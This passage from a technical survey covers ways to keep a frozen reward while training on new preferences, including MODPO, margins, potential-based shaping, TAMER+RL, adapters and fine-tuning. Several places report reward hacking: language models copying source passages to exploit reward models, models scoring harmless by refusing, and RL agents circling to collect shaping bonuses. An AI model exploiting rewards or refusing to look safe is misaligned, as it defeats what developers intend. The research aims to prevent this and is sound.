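1. The developer wants a policy for the reward w·rnew + (1 − w)·r0, where rnew is the unknown reward behind the new labels and w is its weight.
2. By the DPO formula, the best policy for that mixture satisfies w·rnew + (1 − w)·r0 = h + β log Z.
3. Solving for the unknown reward gives rnew = (h − (1 − w)·r0 + β log Z) / w.
4. The labels concern only the new aspect, so the Bradley–Terry model applies to rnew. Z cancels as before.

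If the labeller chose A, the loss is therefore

loss = −log σ((Δh − (1 − w) Δ0) / w)

For the running example with w = 0.5, MODPO's average loss is lowest when (Δh − 0.75) / 0.5 = −0.85, which gives Δh = +0.33, the intended difference. The two losses initially push in opposite directions. A language model that begins as a copy of the reference policy has Δh = 0, so MODPO's formula gives A a probability of σ(−1.5) = 0.18. Labellers picked A 30% of the time, so the average update raises A relative to B. The offset loss initially gives A a probability of 0.82 for the same pair, so its average update lowers A relative to B.

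How much this changes the language model's behaviour depends on β. With a difference of 0.33, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.9 at β = 0.5 and by about 26 at β = 0.1.

The offset loss and MODPO respond differently to random labels. If half of the labellers pick each response, L is zero. The offset loss then drives the total difference to zero, which removes the effect of r0. Under MODPO, Δh goes to (1 − w)Δ0, so the policy follows the frozen reward alone. Zhou and colleagues use this property when none of the objectives has preference labels, by assigning random labels to pairs of responses and putting all of the rewards into the subtracted term.

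As with a correction, the loss needs only r0's scores, and Zhou and colleagues' implementation takes just two more lines of code than DPO.

### What MODPO's experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks with language models of 7 billion parameters. For safety alignment, in which the models answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, they used 10,000 examples from a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained a harmlessness reward and froze it, then trained the language models on the helpfulness labels. The frozen reward was learned from preference labels, unlike those in the robotics experiments described earlier.

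The other task was to answer questions at length using a given passage. The frozen rewards came from public models that scored relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. The new labels recorded which answer people preferred overall. Because these labels judge the whole answer, the offset loss would also have suited them, by the reasoning above. When r0 scores accuracy, MODPO counts accuracy twice, through the labellers' overall preference and through r0. That makes sense if the developer wants more accuracy than the labellers' choices imply, but w then no longer measures the full importance of accuracy.

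Zhou and colleagues mainly compared their method with multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which trains a reward model for each objective, adds their scores with chosen weights and runs reinforcement learning on the sum. In the safety experiments, they also tried averaging the weights of two DPO models, and training one model on a weighted mixture of two DPO losses. Another baseline was best-of-n, which generated up to 128 responses and kept the highest-scoring one.

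The researchers trained a model at each of several weights and plotted each model's two scores. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. In a synthetic version of the safety task, two existing reward models supplied the labels and also scored the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can become harmless by refusing to answer. MODPO also beat both other ways of combining DPO models. With human labels, MODPO's front was better than MORLHF's, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

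MODPO also consistently beat MORLHF on the long answers, but those scores came from the same kind of reward models that guided the training, so a model that exploited the reward models' weaknesses would have scored well. Some models with a high weight on accuracy or completeness learned to copy passages straight from the source. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic evaluators rather than people.

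The claim that MODPO needs three times less computation than MORLHF is based on training one language model. MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours for safety and 9.4 for long answers, while MORLHF took 13.8 and 34.0. Most of the saving came from avoiding reinforcement learning, which generates new responses throughout training. A developer can reuse the same frozen reward at every weight, but still has to train a separate language model for each weight.

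### What later work made of it

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether MODPO improves the frozen objective as well as the labelled one. They used helpfulness for the labels and a second quality for the frozen reward, in seven combinations. On HelpSteer, the models improved on both helpfulness and correctness at every weight. With 90% of the weight on correctness, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. Coherence and helpfulness also improved together. Brevity and helpfulness traded off, as expected from how often the two disagreed.

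The results were worse on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the training responses. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each served as the frozen objective, and each fell below its starting level at every weight. The models had begun to write very long, repetitive answers, sometimes averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition during generation, the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so part of the apparent failure came from repetition rather than a real conflict between objectives.

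MODPO's derivation does not rule out this result. It describes the best policy for a weighted reward, whereas training adjusts the model on a limited set of response pairs. A trained model can drift towards long responses unlike any in those pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so some of the differences between weights may also be due to chance. Even so, whether a model retains the frozen objective needs to be tested on newly generated responses.

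Training a separate model for every weight is also still inconvenient. Tsoi and Dönmez tried using the nearest available model, or averaging the adapters of the two nearest models. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the desired weight. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the weights in the prompt so that one model can cover many trade-offs, and reports a front comparable to the one from separately trained MORLHF models. *AMoPO* (2025) raises the related objection that MODPO requires several models during training, and proposes a method that uses neither a reward model nor a reference policy.

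*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the work of labelling each aspect separately. The labeller compares two responses on one aspect at a time, and the system chooses which comparisons to request. It favours those where its estimate of the labeller's answer differs from the current policy's preference, because those labels should change the policy most. With 1,800 labels on helpfulness and harmlessness, a 9-billion-parameter model reached an average reward of 10.72, against 9.37 with randomly chosen comparisons. The gains were much smaller on datasets with four or five aspects. Vu and colleagues also found that discarding every pair where one response is better on one aspect but worse on another can make alignment worse, since those pairs contain useful information about the trade-off.

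### Fixed rewards that set a margin

MODPO's subtracted term resembles a margin, a device that makes a model prefer the chosen response by more than a small amount. The usual form is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

When the margin m is the same for every pair, it makes preferences stronger without adding another objective. If 70% of labellers pick B and m = 1, the fitted difference (A minus B) is −1.43 instead of −0.85. MODPO's term, by contrast, can be positive or negative. If the frozen reward is higher for the rejected response, the term reduces the advantage that the chosen response needs, and may even allow the rejected response to have the advantage.

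*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that take margins from human ratings or from a separate reward model. If that reward model measures the same quality as the labels, subtracting its score difference counts this quality twice. The policy then learns a stronger version of the same preference, whereas MODPO is meant to combine different preferences. Chittepu and colleagues avoid a separate reward model. They ask which of two preferences is stronger, and use the current model's score difference for the weaker one as the margin for the stronger one. Each update treats this margin as a constant, but it changes as the model learns.

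*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also computes margins from the policy's current scores, with larger margins for pairs the policy already separates clearly and smaller ones for ambiguous pairs, whose labels may be noisy. Neither method takes its margins from a frozen reward, so neither preserves an older objective.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) uses a fixed reward model to weight each pair's loss rather than to subtract a margin inside it. Rho first trains the reward model on the same comparisons as the policy. The weights make the policy learn a stronger preference than the reward model's when the two responses have similar scores, and a weaker one when the scores are far apart. On a summarisation task, this beat the strongest alternative by about 5% at standard sampling settings. A label that mildly contradicts the fixed reward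 gets a weight below 1, so it counts for less than in ordinary DPO, whereas under the offset loss such labels have the larger effect.

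## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, and bias that changes it

If a frozen reward stays in the objective the policy maximises, it can change which behaviour is best. Researchers have studied the effects of added rewards since the 1990s under the name reward shaping. The term comes from experimental psychology. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* how B. F. Skinner trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

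Shaping loosely means adding any reward that encourages progress. In the strict sense, it means potential-based shaping, which adds a reward whose form guarantees that the best policies stay the same. Any other fixed reward term is an additive bias and may change which policy is best.

### How the potentials cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the main theorem in 1999. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives the theorem and its proof. It concerns the same additions that comparisons of complete episodes cannot reveal. With a potential Φ(s) for each state, the designer adds to the reward for moving from s to s′:

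F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Over three steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] = γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

The agent receives each potential on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0) is left. The agent can't choose where it starts, so Φ(s0) affects every policy equally. The other term has to disappear, which requires some conditions:

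- The potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A neural network will not output zero there unless the developer forces it to.
- If episodes can go on forever, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within some bound, so that γ^T Φ(sT) shrinks to zero.
- If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state after which there are no more rewards.

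The first condition is easy to overlook. In *PhysEDA* (2026), an agent builds a circuit layout from an empty one, and the shaping leaves a term that depends on the final layout. This term can favour one layout over another unless the final potential is the same for all layouts.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of the action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It subtracts the same amount for every action in a state, so the order of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. If the potential also depends on the action, the amount subtracted differs between actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back when choosing an action.

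The theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward is not potential-based, then for some environment and task reward, every policy that is optimal under the combined reward is suboptimal for the task. The added reward may still be harmless in the developer's environment. Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and these include more than potential-based shaping.

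None of this guarantees faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes potentials from a language model, warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states. Klassen suggests using an estimate of the best return from each state as the potential. For example, on a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

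Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent whose action values start at the potentials. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are promising, which the agent can correct with experience. By contrast, a frozen reward that stays in the objective permanently affects what the agent is trying to achieve.

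### A bonus that makes circling pay

Klassen illustrates the danger with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions, left or right, gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between positions. These moves then give a reward of 2, while moves to the left still give −1, so an agent that steps right and then left gains 1 and can repeat the loop.

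The table gives the return from the leftmost position with γ = 0.999. The potential-based version assigns potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 to the four positions, and 0 to the goal.

| Reward | Go straight to the goal | Step right and left forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | −1,000 |
| Original plus 3 for each move right | 106 | 501 |
| Original plus potential-based shaping | 106 | −991 |

Both additions reward the first step to the right by about 3. The plain bonus has no penalty for stepping back, so circling becomes nearly five times as valuable as finishing. The potential-based version subtracts about 3 for each step left. It raises the returns for circling and finishing by exactly 9, because the potential at the start is 9 below zero.

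The plain bonus is sometimes harmless. With γ = 0.99, circling is worth 51 and finishing is worth 103, so the agent would still go to the goal. A developer who tests a bonus at one discount factor can't assume it is safe at another.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training a simulated bicycle rider. In their account, which Klassen quotes, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

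A frozen reward model added unchanged is normally an additive bias of this kind. With γ = 1, potential-based rewards sum to zero around any loop that returns to its starting state, but ordinary reward model training doesn't make the model's scores do so. For instance, a model that has learned to reward smooth walking will give a robot a positive total reward for every smooth lap of the room.

When a reward model scores a language model's response as a whole, the episode has one step. The final potential is zero, so the shaping term is just −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Potential-based shaping therefore can't help choose between whole responses. It could only give earlier feedback on parts of a response.

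Developers often want the bias. For example, a robot that already follows a person without collisions should keep doing so when it learns to walk on the person's right. Suppose the new reward covers only the robot's position. If the developer converts the old reward into potential-based shaping, the theorem guarantees that the best policies are those for the new reward alone, so avoiding collisions no longer counts. An old reward that is part of the goal therefore has to stay in the objective as a bias. Potential-based shaping suits an old reward that serves as a hint about a goal that another reward fully specifies.

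### Turning an old reward into a potential

When the old reward is only a hint, the simplest way to convert it is to use its score as the potential. This loses much of its information, because the converted version rewards reaching a good state but not staying in it. If the old reward gives 1 for every step in a safe area, the converted version gives about 1 for entering the area, nearly 0 for staying and −1 for leaving.

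Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example with potentials that depend on the action. An expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, the difference between the two potentials is zero, so the agent gets no encouragement when it moves from one state to the other.

Their solution is to learn a potential whose differences reproduce the expert's reward, which can be any bounded function Re(s, a):

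1. While the agent learns its task, the algorithm learns a second set of action values, Φ(s, a), for the reward −Re.
2. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy Φ(s, a) = −Re(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, where a′ is the next action.
3. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = Re(s, a), so the potential-based term equals the expert's reward on average.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent given the plain bonus got worse over time because it found a cycle it could repeat for reward. An agent given the learned potential reached good performance much faster than one without any advice. The method also did best at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The plain bonus did less damage there because the aim was to keep going as long as possible.

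The third step is suspect because, if the shaping term equals the expert's reward on average, it is hard to see how only one of them could change the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. Harutyunyan and colleagues had calculated that shaping lowers each action value by the potential's initial value, Φ0(s, a), so starting the potentials at zero would remove any bias. But along a trajectory from time t, the potentials cancel except for the current one, Φt(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

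After enough training, −Φ(s, a) is the expected return from the expert's reward. The agent therefore ranks actions by their task value plus the value of the advice, as it would if the expert's reward was added directly. The original experiments used only helpful advice, so the problem did not appear.

Behboudian and colleagues repaired the method by adding the current potential, Φ, back when the agent chooses an action. This restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Judging from the algebra, the likely reason is that adding Φ back removes the advice from the action values just when the agent needs it.

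### Letting the old term fade

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choices towards the advice at the start and gradually reduces the bias to zero. Bad advice can still mislead the agent until then. In their experiments, agents learned faster with useful advice and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the same principle as reducing the size of the shaping rewards by the end of training.

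The guarantee applies only after the bias is gone and the agent has had time to recover from it. If the weight is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, it halves about every 34 episodes, so 13% is left after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. That may be too fast for a task in which the agent needs thousands of episodes to find the goal.

When the old reward is part of the goal, fading it out has the same drawback as using it as a potential. A robot whose collision penalty fades to zero ends up training on an objective that no longer penalizes collisions.

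### TAMER+RL: a human reward model as a guide

Knox and Stone made the most detailed comparison of ways to use a frozen human reward model alongside a task reward. They started from TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The system learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

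TAMER assumes that the trainer has considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a button, so it does not add up predicted rewards over time. Agents learned quickly this way but often stopped improving earlier than agents trained on the task reward. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) therefore trained the human reward model first, froze it, and used it to help SARSA(λ), a standard learner that estimates action values from the task reward.

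The test task was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −1. Knox and Stone used the best of 19 trainers' models and one of about average quality. They ran each of eight combinations at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run.

| How the agent used the human reward model | Effect on reward over all 500 episodes |
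|---|---|
| Added its score to the task reward, with a fading weight | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Took its score as an extra input when estimating action values | Worse |
| Started with action values that matched its scores | Small and inconsistent gain |
| Added its score to the action values at a constant weight | Better |
| Treated its favourite action as an additional option | Better with the best model, much worse with the average one |
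| Added its score to the action values only when choosing, with a fading weight | Best |
| Let it choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
| Used its highest score in each state as a potential | Least effect |

Knox and Stone faded the human model's weights over time so that the optimal policies would stay the same. The methods that affect only the choice of action also leave the task reward unchanged. Of the two methods that change the reward, only the potential preserves the optimal policies without fading, provided that the theorem's conditions hold, but it had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. The potential takes the highest score in each state, which discards the information about actions. They also note that the trainers may have adapted their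 feedback to TAMER, which does not use information about states. A reward learned from comparisons of longer behaviour might make a better potential.

The starting action values also mattered. SARSA(λ) alone did best when all its estimates started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. From there, estimates can only fall. The agent first tried the actions that the human model favoured, so their estimates fell first and soon dropped below those of untried actions. Almost every combination worked better when the estimates started at about −120. A developer who adds a frozen reward may therefore need to adjust the learner too.

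In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the four most successful combinations on Mountain Car and also tested them on a pole-balancing task. They varied the weight of the human model because the 2010 results used the best weight for each method. The two methods that affected only the choice of action again did best on both tasks, and worked across a wider range of weights. On the pole task, adding the human score to the reward made no significant difference, even at the best weight.

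Knox and Stone concluded that a model of human feedback helps more by guiding what the agent tries than by changing the rewards it learns from. If the model influences only the choice of action, the agent still learns accurate values for the task. Adding the model's score to the reward biases those values, and the agent must unlearn the bias as the score's weight is reduced. However, both tasks were small, the learner was simple, and an author trained the model for the pole task. The experiments also measured success only by task reward, so they do not show how best to preserve an old objective.

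In the same 2012 paper, they let the trainer give feedback while the agent was already learning from the task reward. Their system raises the human model's influence in situations similar to those the trainer has recently judged, and lowers it when no feedback arrives. A single fading weight would not work here because feedback can arrive at any time. Every version did better than SARSA(λ) alone, but each had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

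### A frozen human reward with a fixed weight

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) also froze a human reward model and added it to a task reward, but kept its weight constant. Their simulated off-road robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The task reward covered progress, collisions and smooth control. They intended the human reward to change the best policy by favouring routes that people find safer or more comfortable, even if those routes earn slightly less task reward.

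People compared 350 pairs of clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and ticked reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Nayak and colleagues then froze it, normalised both rewards and trained the policy on

task reward + λ × human reward

with λ at 0.1 or 0.2. In their main comparison at λ = 0.2, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, against 67.5% with the task reward alone. Its average path was about the same length.

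The gain depended on how they trained the human reward. The table compares four versions, with results for λ = 0.1 before the slash and λ = 0.2 after it. The last column reports the judgments of three annotators, who compared pairs of routes without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Human reward trained on | Success rate | Clearance from obstacles | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
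| Choices only | 67% / 65% | 1.82 / 1.78 | 33% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 68% | 1.90 / 2.01 | 65% / 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or uneven rewards | 75% / 82% | 1.80 / 2.05 | 68% / 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78% / 73% | 1.99 / 2.18 | 67% / 80% |

A model trained on choices alone did not improve on the task reward's 67.5%, and the annotators liked its routes least. The policy trains on the reward for each step, but comparisons of clips don't determine that reward, so Nayak and colleagues added a penalty on large scores and sudden changes from one step to the next. The penalty helped at least as much as the reasons did.

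These differences come from a few dozen runs per version in four test scenes, and some are within the reported variation. The full method's success rate at λ = 0.2 is also 73% in the table, below the 77.5% in the main comparison. The results still suggest that a frozen reward can predict people's choices but add little when a policy trains on it. Nayak and colleagues did not try a fading weight, so the results do not show whether one would have done better.

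### What a trainable correction can and cannot cancel

The task reward was fixed in all these experiments, so a harmful bias remained unless the designer removed it. A trainable correction g can learn to cancel the bias, as it did when Cao and colleagues froze a reward with the wrong sign. Residual Q-learning, which adds a new reward to the unknown one underlying an existing policy, cannot remove a bad part of the old objective this way.

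But g changes only where the comparisons disagree with the total reward, and in the row of positions they can agree with it even when r0 is faulty. Suppose r0 is the faulty reward, with 2 for a move right, −1 for a move left and 100 for the goal, and g starts at zero. A labeller compares a clip of two steps right, which scores 4, with a clip of one step right and one step left, which scores 1, and prefers the first, which makes more progress. The total reward already gives that answer a probability of 0.95, so g hardly changes.

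Longer clips don't necessarily help. In 50 steps, circling earns 25 and going straight to the goal earns 106, so the total reward again ranks the clips as the labeller would. Circling earns more only after 212 steps. With γ = 0.999, the policy would still learn to circle, even though the total reward ranks all these clips correctly. Comparing two clips of the circling policy wouldn't reveal the fault either, because the labeller would see the same behaviour in both and call it a tie.

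A comparison between finishing and 300 steps of circling would expose it. The total reward is 150 for circling and 106 for finishing, so a label in favour of finishing would produce almost the largest possible gradient on g. If labellers counted only the penalty for each step, they would rate the two short clips as equal, and minimising the loss would remove the bonus for moving right.

The agent's reward keeps changing while g is being trained. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods with adaptive rewards and finds that the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stably an agent learns is still unresolved. If the correction adapts slowly, the agent has more time to practise the behaviour that r0 wrongly rewards, but if it adapts quickly, the agent's value estimates go out of date sooner.

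## Freezing compared with fine-tuning and adapters

Freezing r0 leaves its faults in place, and g can cancel them only if the comparisons expose them. Fine-tuning changes r0's weights, so it can remove a fault from r0 itself. But it can also make correct scores wrong, because the weights that produce one wrong score also help produce many correct ones.

### How a few hundred comparisons can erase a reward

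Marta and colleagues demonstrate reward forgetting with a simulated robot arm that had learned to close a drawer. They fine-tuned all the weights of its reward model on 200 synthetic comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right rather than the left, then plotted the new scores for states and actions sampled from the original policy. High scores remained only in a narrow region. A policy trained on this reward learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but no longer closed it, and might push the table from the right instead.

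Both clips in such a pair show the drawer closing, so the labels give no information about whether closing still matters, and nothing in the loss keeps the old scores from changing. The 200 answers are also far too few to determine the network's weights, since the two matrices between its three 256-unit hidden layers alone contain 131,072 of them.

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the labels take the old task into account. In Marta and colleagues' benchmark tests, the simulated labeller compared sums of the old and new rewards, with an error rate of about 10%. Fine-tuning still lost much of the old behaviour.

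### An adapter on frozen weights

Their method, FLoRA, is the adapter described earlier. For a layer with frozen weights W, trainable matrices B and A, and input c, the output before the activation function becomes

h = Wc + (α/k) BAc

where k is the rank, which sets how many columns B and how many rows A has, and α sets the adapter's strength. Marta and colleagues used k = 16 and α/k = 1. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives exactly the old scores, like a total reward with g = 0. A starts with random values because if both matrices were zero, neither would receive a gradient and the adapter could not learn.

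The experiments covered six simulated tasks. In three, a robot arm closes a drawer or presses a button, and the new "style" reward penalises it for being on the left. In the others, a walker, cheetah or four-legged robot moves around, and the style reward rises with the height of its body or head. The old reward models had learned from between 500 and 20,000 comparisons. Learning the new reward was limited to 200 or 400 comparisons for the arm and 20 to 100 for the other robots.

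The experiments compared the adapter with fine-tuning, co-training and SURF. Fine-tuning changed every weight using only the new comparisons, while co-training changed every weight using both the old and new ones. SURF, a semi-supervised method, adds training pairs by labelling clips the reward model is already confident about and by cropping labelled clips. The table gives returns for some settings, with the old reward before the slash and the style reward after it. Higher is better for both.

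| Task and new comparisons | Adapter | Fine-tuning | Co-training | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 2,971 / −18 | 2,432 / −29 | 3,506 / −126 |
| Close drawer, 400 | 4,622 / −4 | 3,412 / −11 | 3,663 / −3 | 4,203 / −1 |
| Press button, 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 210 / −22 | 1,035 / −5 | 738 / −21 |
| Walker, 50 | 482 / 633 | 328 / 722 | 561 / 826 | 577 / 775 |
| Walker, 100 | 686 / 917 | 333 / 864 | 622 / 916 | 632 / 856 |

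Fine-tuning earned the lowest old reward in eleven of the twelve settings. It also earned less style reward than the adapter in eight, so forgetting the old task did not generally improve compliance with the new preference. The arm's style scores need careful interpretation, because an arm that stays on the right and touches nothing avoids the penalty completely.

Marta and colleagues report that on the drawer task, one of six, the adapter's combined reward (old task plus style) was on average 19.46% higher than the baselines'. This figure almost entirely reflects the old task, since style contributes only −94 to the adapter's combined reward of 3,482 at 200 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the adapter's lead is 3% over SURF, 18% over fine-tuning and 45% over co-training.

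Co-training earned more old reward than the adapter in only one of the twelve settings, the walker with 50 comparisons, although access to the comparisons that taught the old reward should make it a strong baseline. It did better on style in seven settings, including that one. Co-training may retain less of the old reward because the old labels were given without regard to style, so some of them contradict the new ones and the model has to compromise. The differences are often smaller than the noise. With 200 comparisons on the button task, the adapter and co-training differ by 9 points on the old reward, while each five-run average has a reported spread of more than 300.

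Using the adapter and SURF together earned more old reward than using either alone in every setting, which suggests that both too few labels and too many trainable weights contribute to the forgetting.

The real-robot tests were small. After 100 comparisons about which side of a person to follow on, the four-legged robot reached its goal position in 65% of 20 runs with the adapter, 75% with SURF and 10% with fine-tuning. It nearly collided with the person in 10% of runs with the adapter, 40% with SURF and 20% with fine-tuning. In a test of closing a real drawer slowly, a robot arm pushed the drawer 2.6 cm with the adapter and 0.05 cm after fine-tuning. No method closed it fully, which Marta and colleagues attribute to differences between the real drawer's spring and the simulated one.

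### When fine-tuning changes too little

In the drawer example, fine-tuning changed the old reward too much. Cao and colleagues describe a case where it changed the reward too little. They trained a reward on demonstrations of a robot arm pressing a button. The agent's success rate levelled off at 20% when they fine-tuned this reward on comparisons, but reached 100% when they froze it and trained a correction.

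They blame the change of loss. The first stage minimised a mean squared error on demonstrations and the second minimised a cross-entropy loss on comparisons, and they say the gradients of the two losses differ in scale and direction. The gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient across the model's weights, fell almost to zero as soon as they changed the loss at 400,000 steps, and the reward model stopped learning. A correction avoids the switch because the trainable network learns only from comparisons.

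This measurement shows that learning stopped, but a difference between two losses does not by itself explain a gradient near zero. The gradient from one comparison is the prediction error, p − y, multiplied by how strongly the score difference changes with the weights. It can be near zero because the model already predicts the labels or because its output barely changes with the weights. The second cause is plausible here because the demonstration reward had a bounded output, and bounded functions flatten near their limits. The slope of tanh, for example, is 1 at zero but 0.0002 at an input of 5. If that was the problem, rescaling the output or replacing the last layer might have made fine-tuning work.

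The 20% against 100% comparison is therefore evidence about one switch between two losses, which Cao and colleagues illustrate on one task. The networks may also have had different amounts of training, because they describe freezing rewards after 1,000,000 steps, well beyond the switch at 400,000. A different change of loss worked better for Muslimani and Taylor, whose method first fits assigned reward values and then comparisons. They report that it matched or improved on methods without the first stage. Marta and colleagues used comparisons in both stages, and fine-tuning changed their models without difficulty.

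### Freezing scores, weights or features

"Freezing a reward model" can refer to different parts of it, and each choice protects something different.

| What the developer freezes | What training can still change | How to recover the old score |
|---|---|---|
| The old model's output, with a separate correction | Only the added term | Read r0 directly |
| The old weights, with an adapter | The computation in each adapted layer | Switch the adapter off |
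| The inner layers, with a new output layer | How the features combine into a score | Keep the old output layer |

An adapter and a correction both add something to a frozen part, but the adapter adds it inside the network, before the activation functions. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, wx) and the model's score is three times that output. If an adapter raises w from 1 to 1.5, the score at x = 2 rises from 6 to 9, while the score at x = −2 stays at 0. If the adapter instead changes w from 1 to −1, the score at x = 2 falls to 0 and the score at x = −2 rises to 6. The adapter's effect on the score depends on what the old network does with each input, so the adapter has no score of its own that a developer could inspect.

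A developer can still subtract the old scores from the adapted ones and call the difference g. But a low-rank adapter does not guarantee that this difference is small, because even a rank-1 change can reverse one direction in a layer's input. If the old scores depend mainly on that direction, nearly all of them change. A separate correction is easier to limit. Cao and colleagues, for instance, keep theirs between −1 and 1 at every step.

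An advantage of the adapter is that it can reuse what the old network has learned to detect. If the old model already computes the distance to a person, a small change of weights can change how that distance affects the reward, whereas a separate network has to learn to compute it again. Neither Marta and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested an adapter against a separate correction to the same frozen reward, so their work doesn't directly show which needs fewer comparisons.

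Freezing the features goes further. The developer assumes that the old inner layers detect everything the new reward needs, and learns only the weight of each feature. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that carries objects near a stove, a laptop or a person. How much the distance to the stove matters, for example, depends on how hot the stove is. For each of three features, they trained a small network to adjust the feature for context, using comparisons about that feature alone. They then learned each new reward as a weighted sum of the three adjusted features.

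Freezing the features worked best with this method. The main competing method trained one shared network on up to 50 different rewards before learning a new one, and it did better with unfrozen features when it had more than a handful of comparisons for the new reward. The shared features may have discarded information that the new reward needed, which a new output layer cannot recover.

The test favoured frozen features in one respect, because the simulated labellers' true rewards were weighted sums of correctly adjusted features. A model with accurate features therefore had only three weights left to learn. A real preference may depend on something that none of the three features measures, such as how fast the arm moves.

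### Resetting the weights and projecting the gradient

A developer can also fine-tune the whole model while limiting how far it moves from the old one. In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh did this by returning to the pre-trained weights each time new comparisons arrived, then adapting again to all the comparisons collected for the new task. They had chosen those weights with a method called meta-learning. For a set of earlier tasks i, each with comparisons D(i), it looks for starting weights ψ that minimise

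Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D(i)), D(i))

Here L is the preference loss and α is the size of a gradient step. The formula measures each task's loss after one step of adaptation.

Hejna and Sadigh compared the reset version with one that began from the same weights but continued training from where the last update left off. The version without resets generally did better than PEBBLE, which used no data from earlier tasks, but worse than the version with resets. They explain that the reward that best fits the data changes as new comparisons arrive, and that starting again lets the model take all of them into account. The version without resets also updated its weights differently, using the Adam optimiser, so the reset may not account for the whole gap.

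Resetting prevents changes from accumulating over many rounds of feedback. It does not protect any particular old score, but Hejna and Sadigh did not need it to, because a robot that has to open a door does not benefit from a reward that still gives it a high score for closing a window.

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a method that does try to preserve old judgements. Its developers started from a reward model for computer-generated images and wanted it to judge pictures from a newer generator. They trained all the weights on 191,466 new comparisons. At every step, they also computed the gradient on a batch from the 285,000 old comparisons. Write n for the gradient on the new batch and m for the gradient on the old one. If n · m is positive, a step that reduces the new loss should also reduce the old loss, and the developers use n unchanged. Otherwise they replace it with

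n − (n · m / ‖m‖²) m

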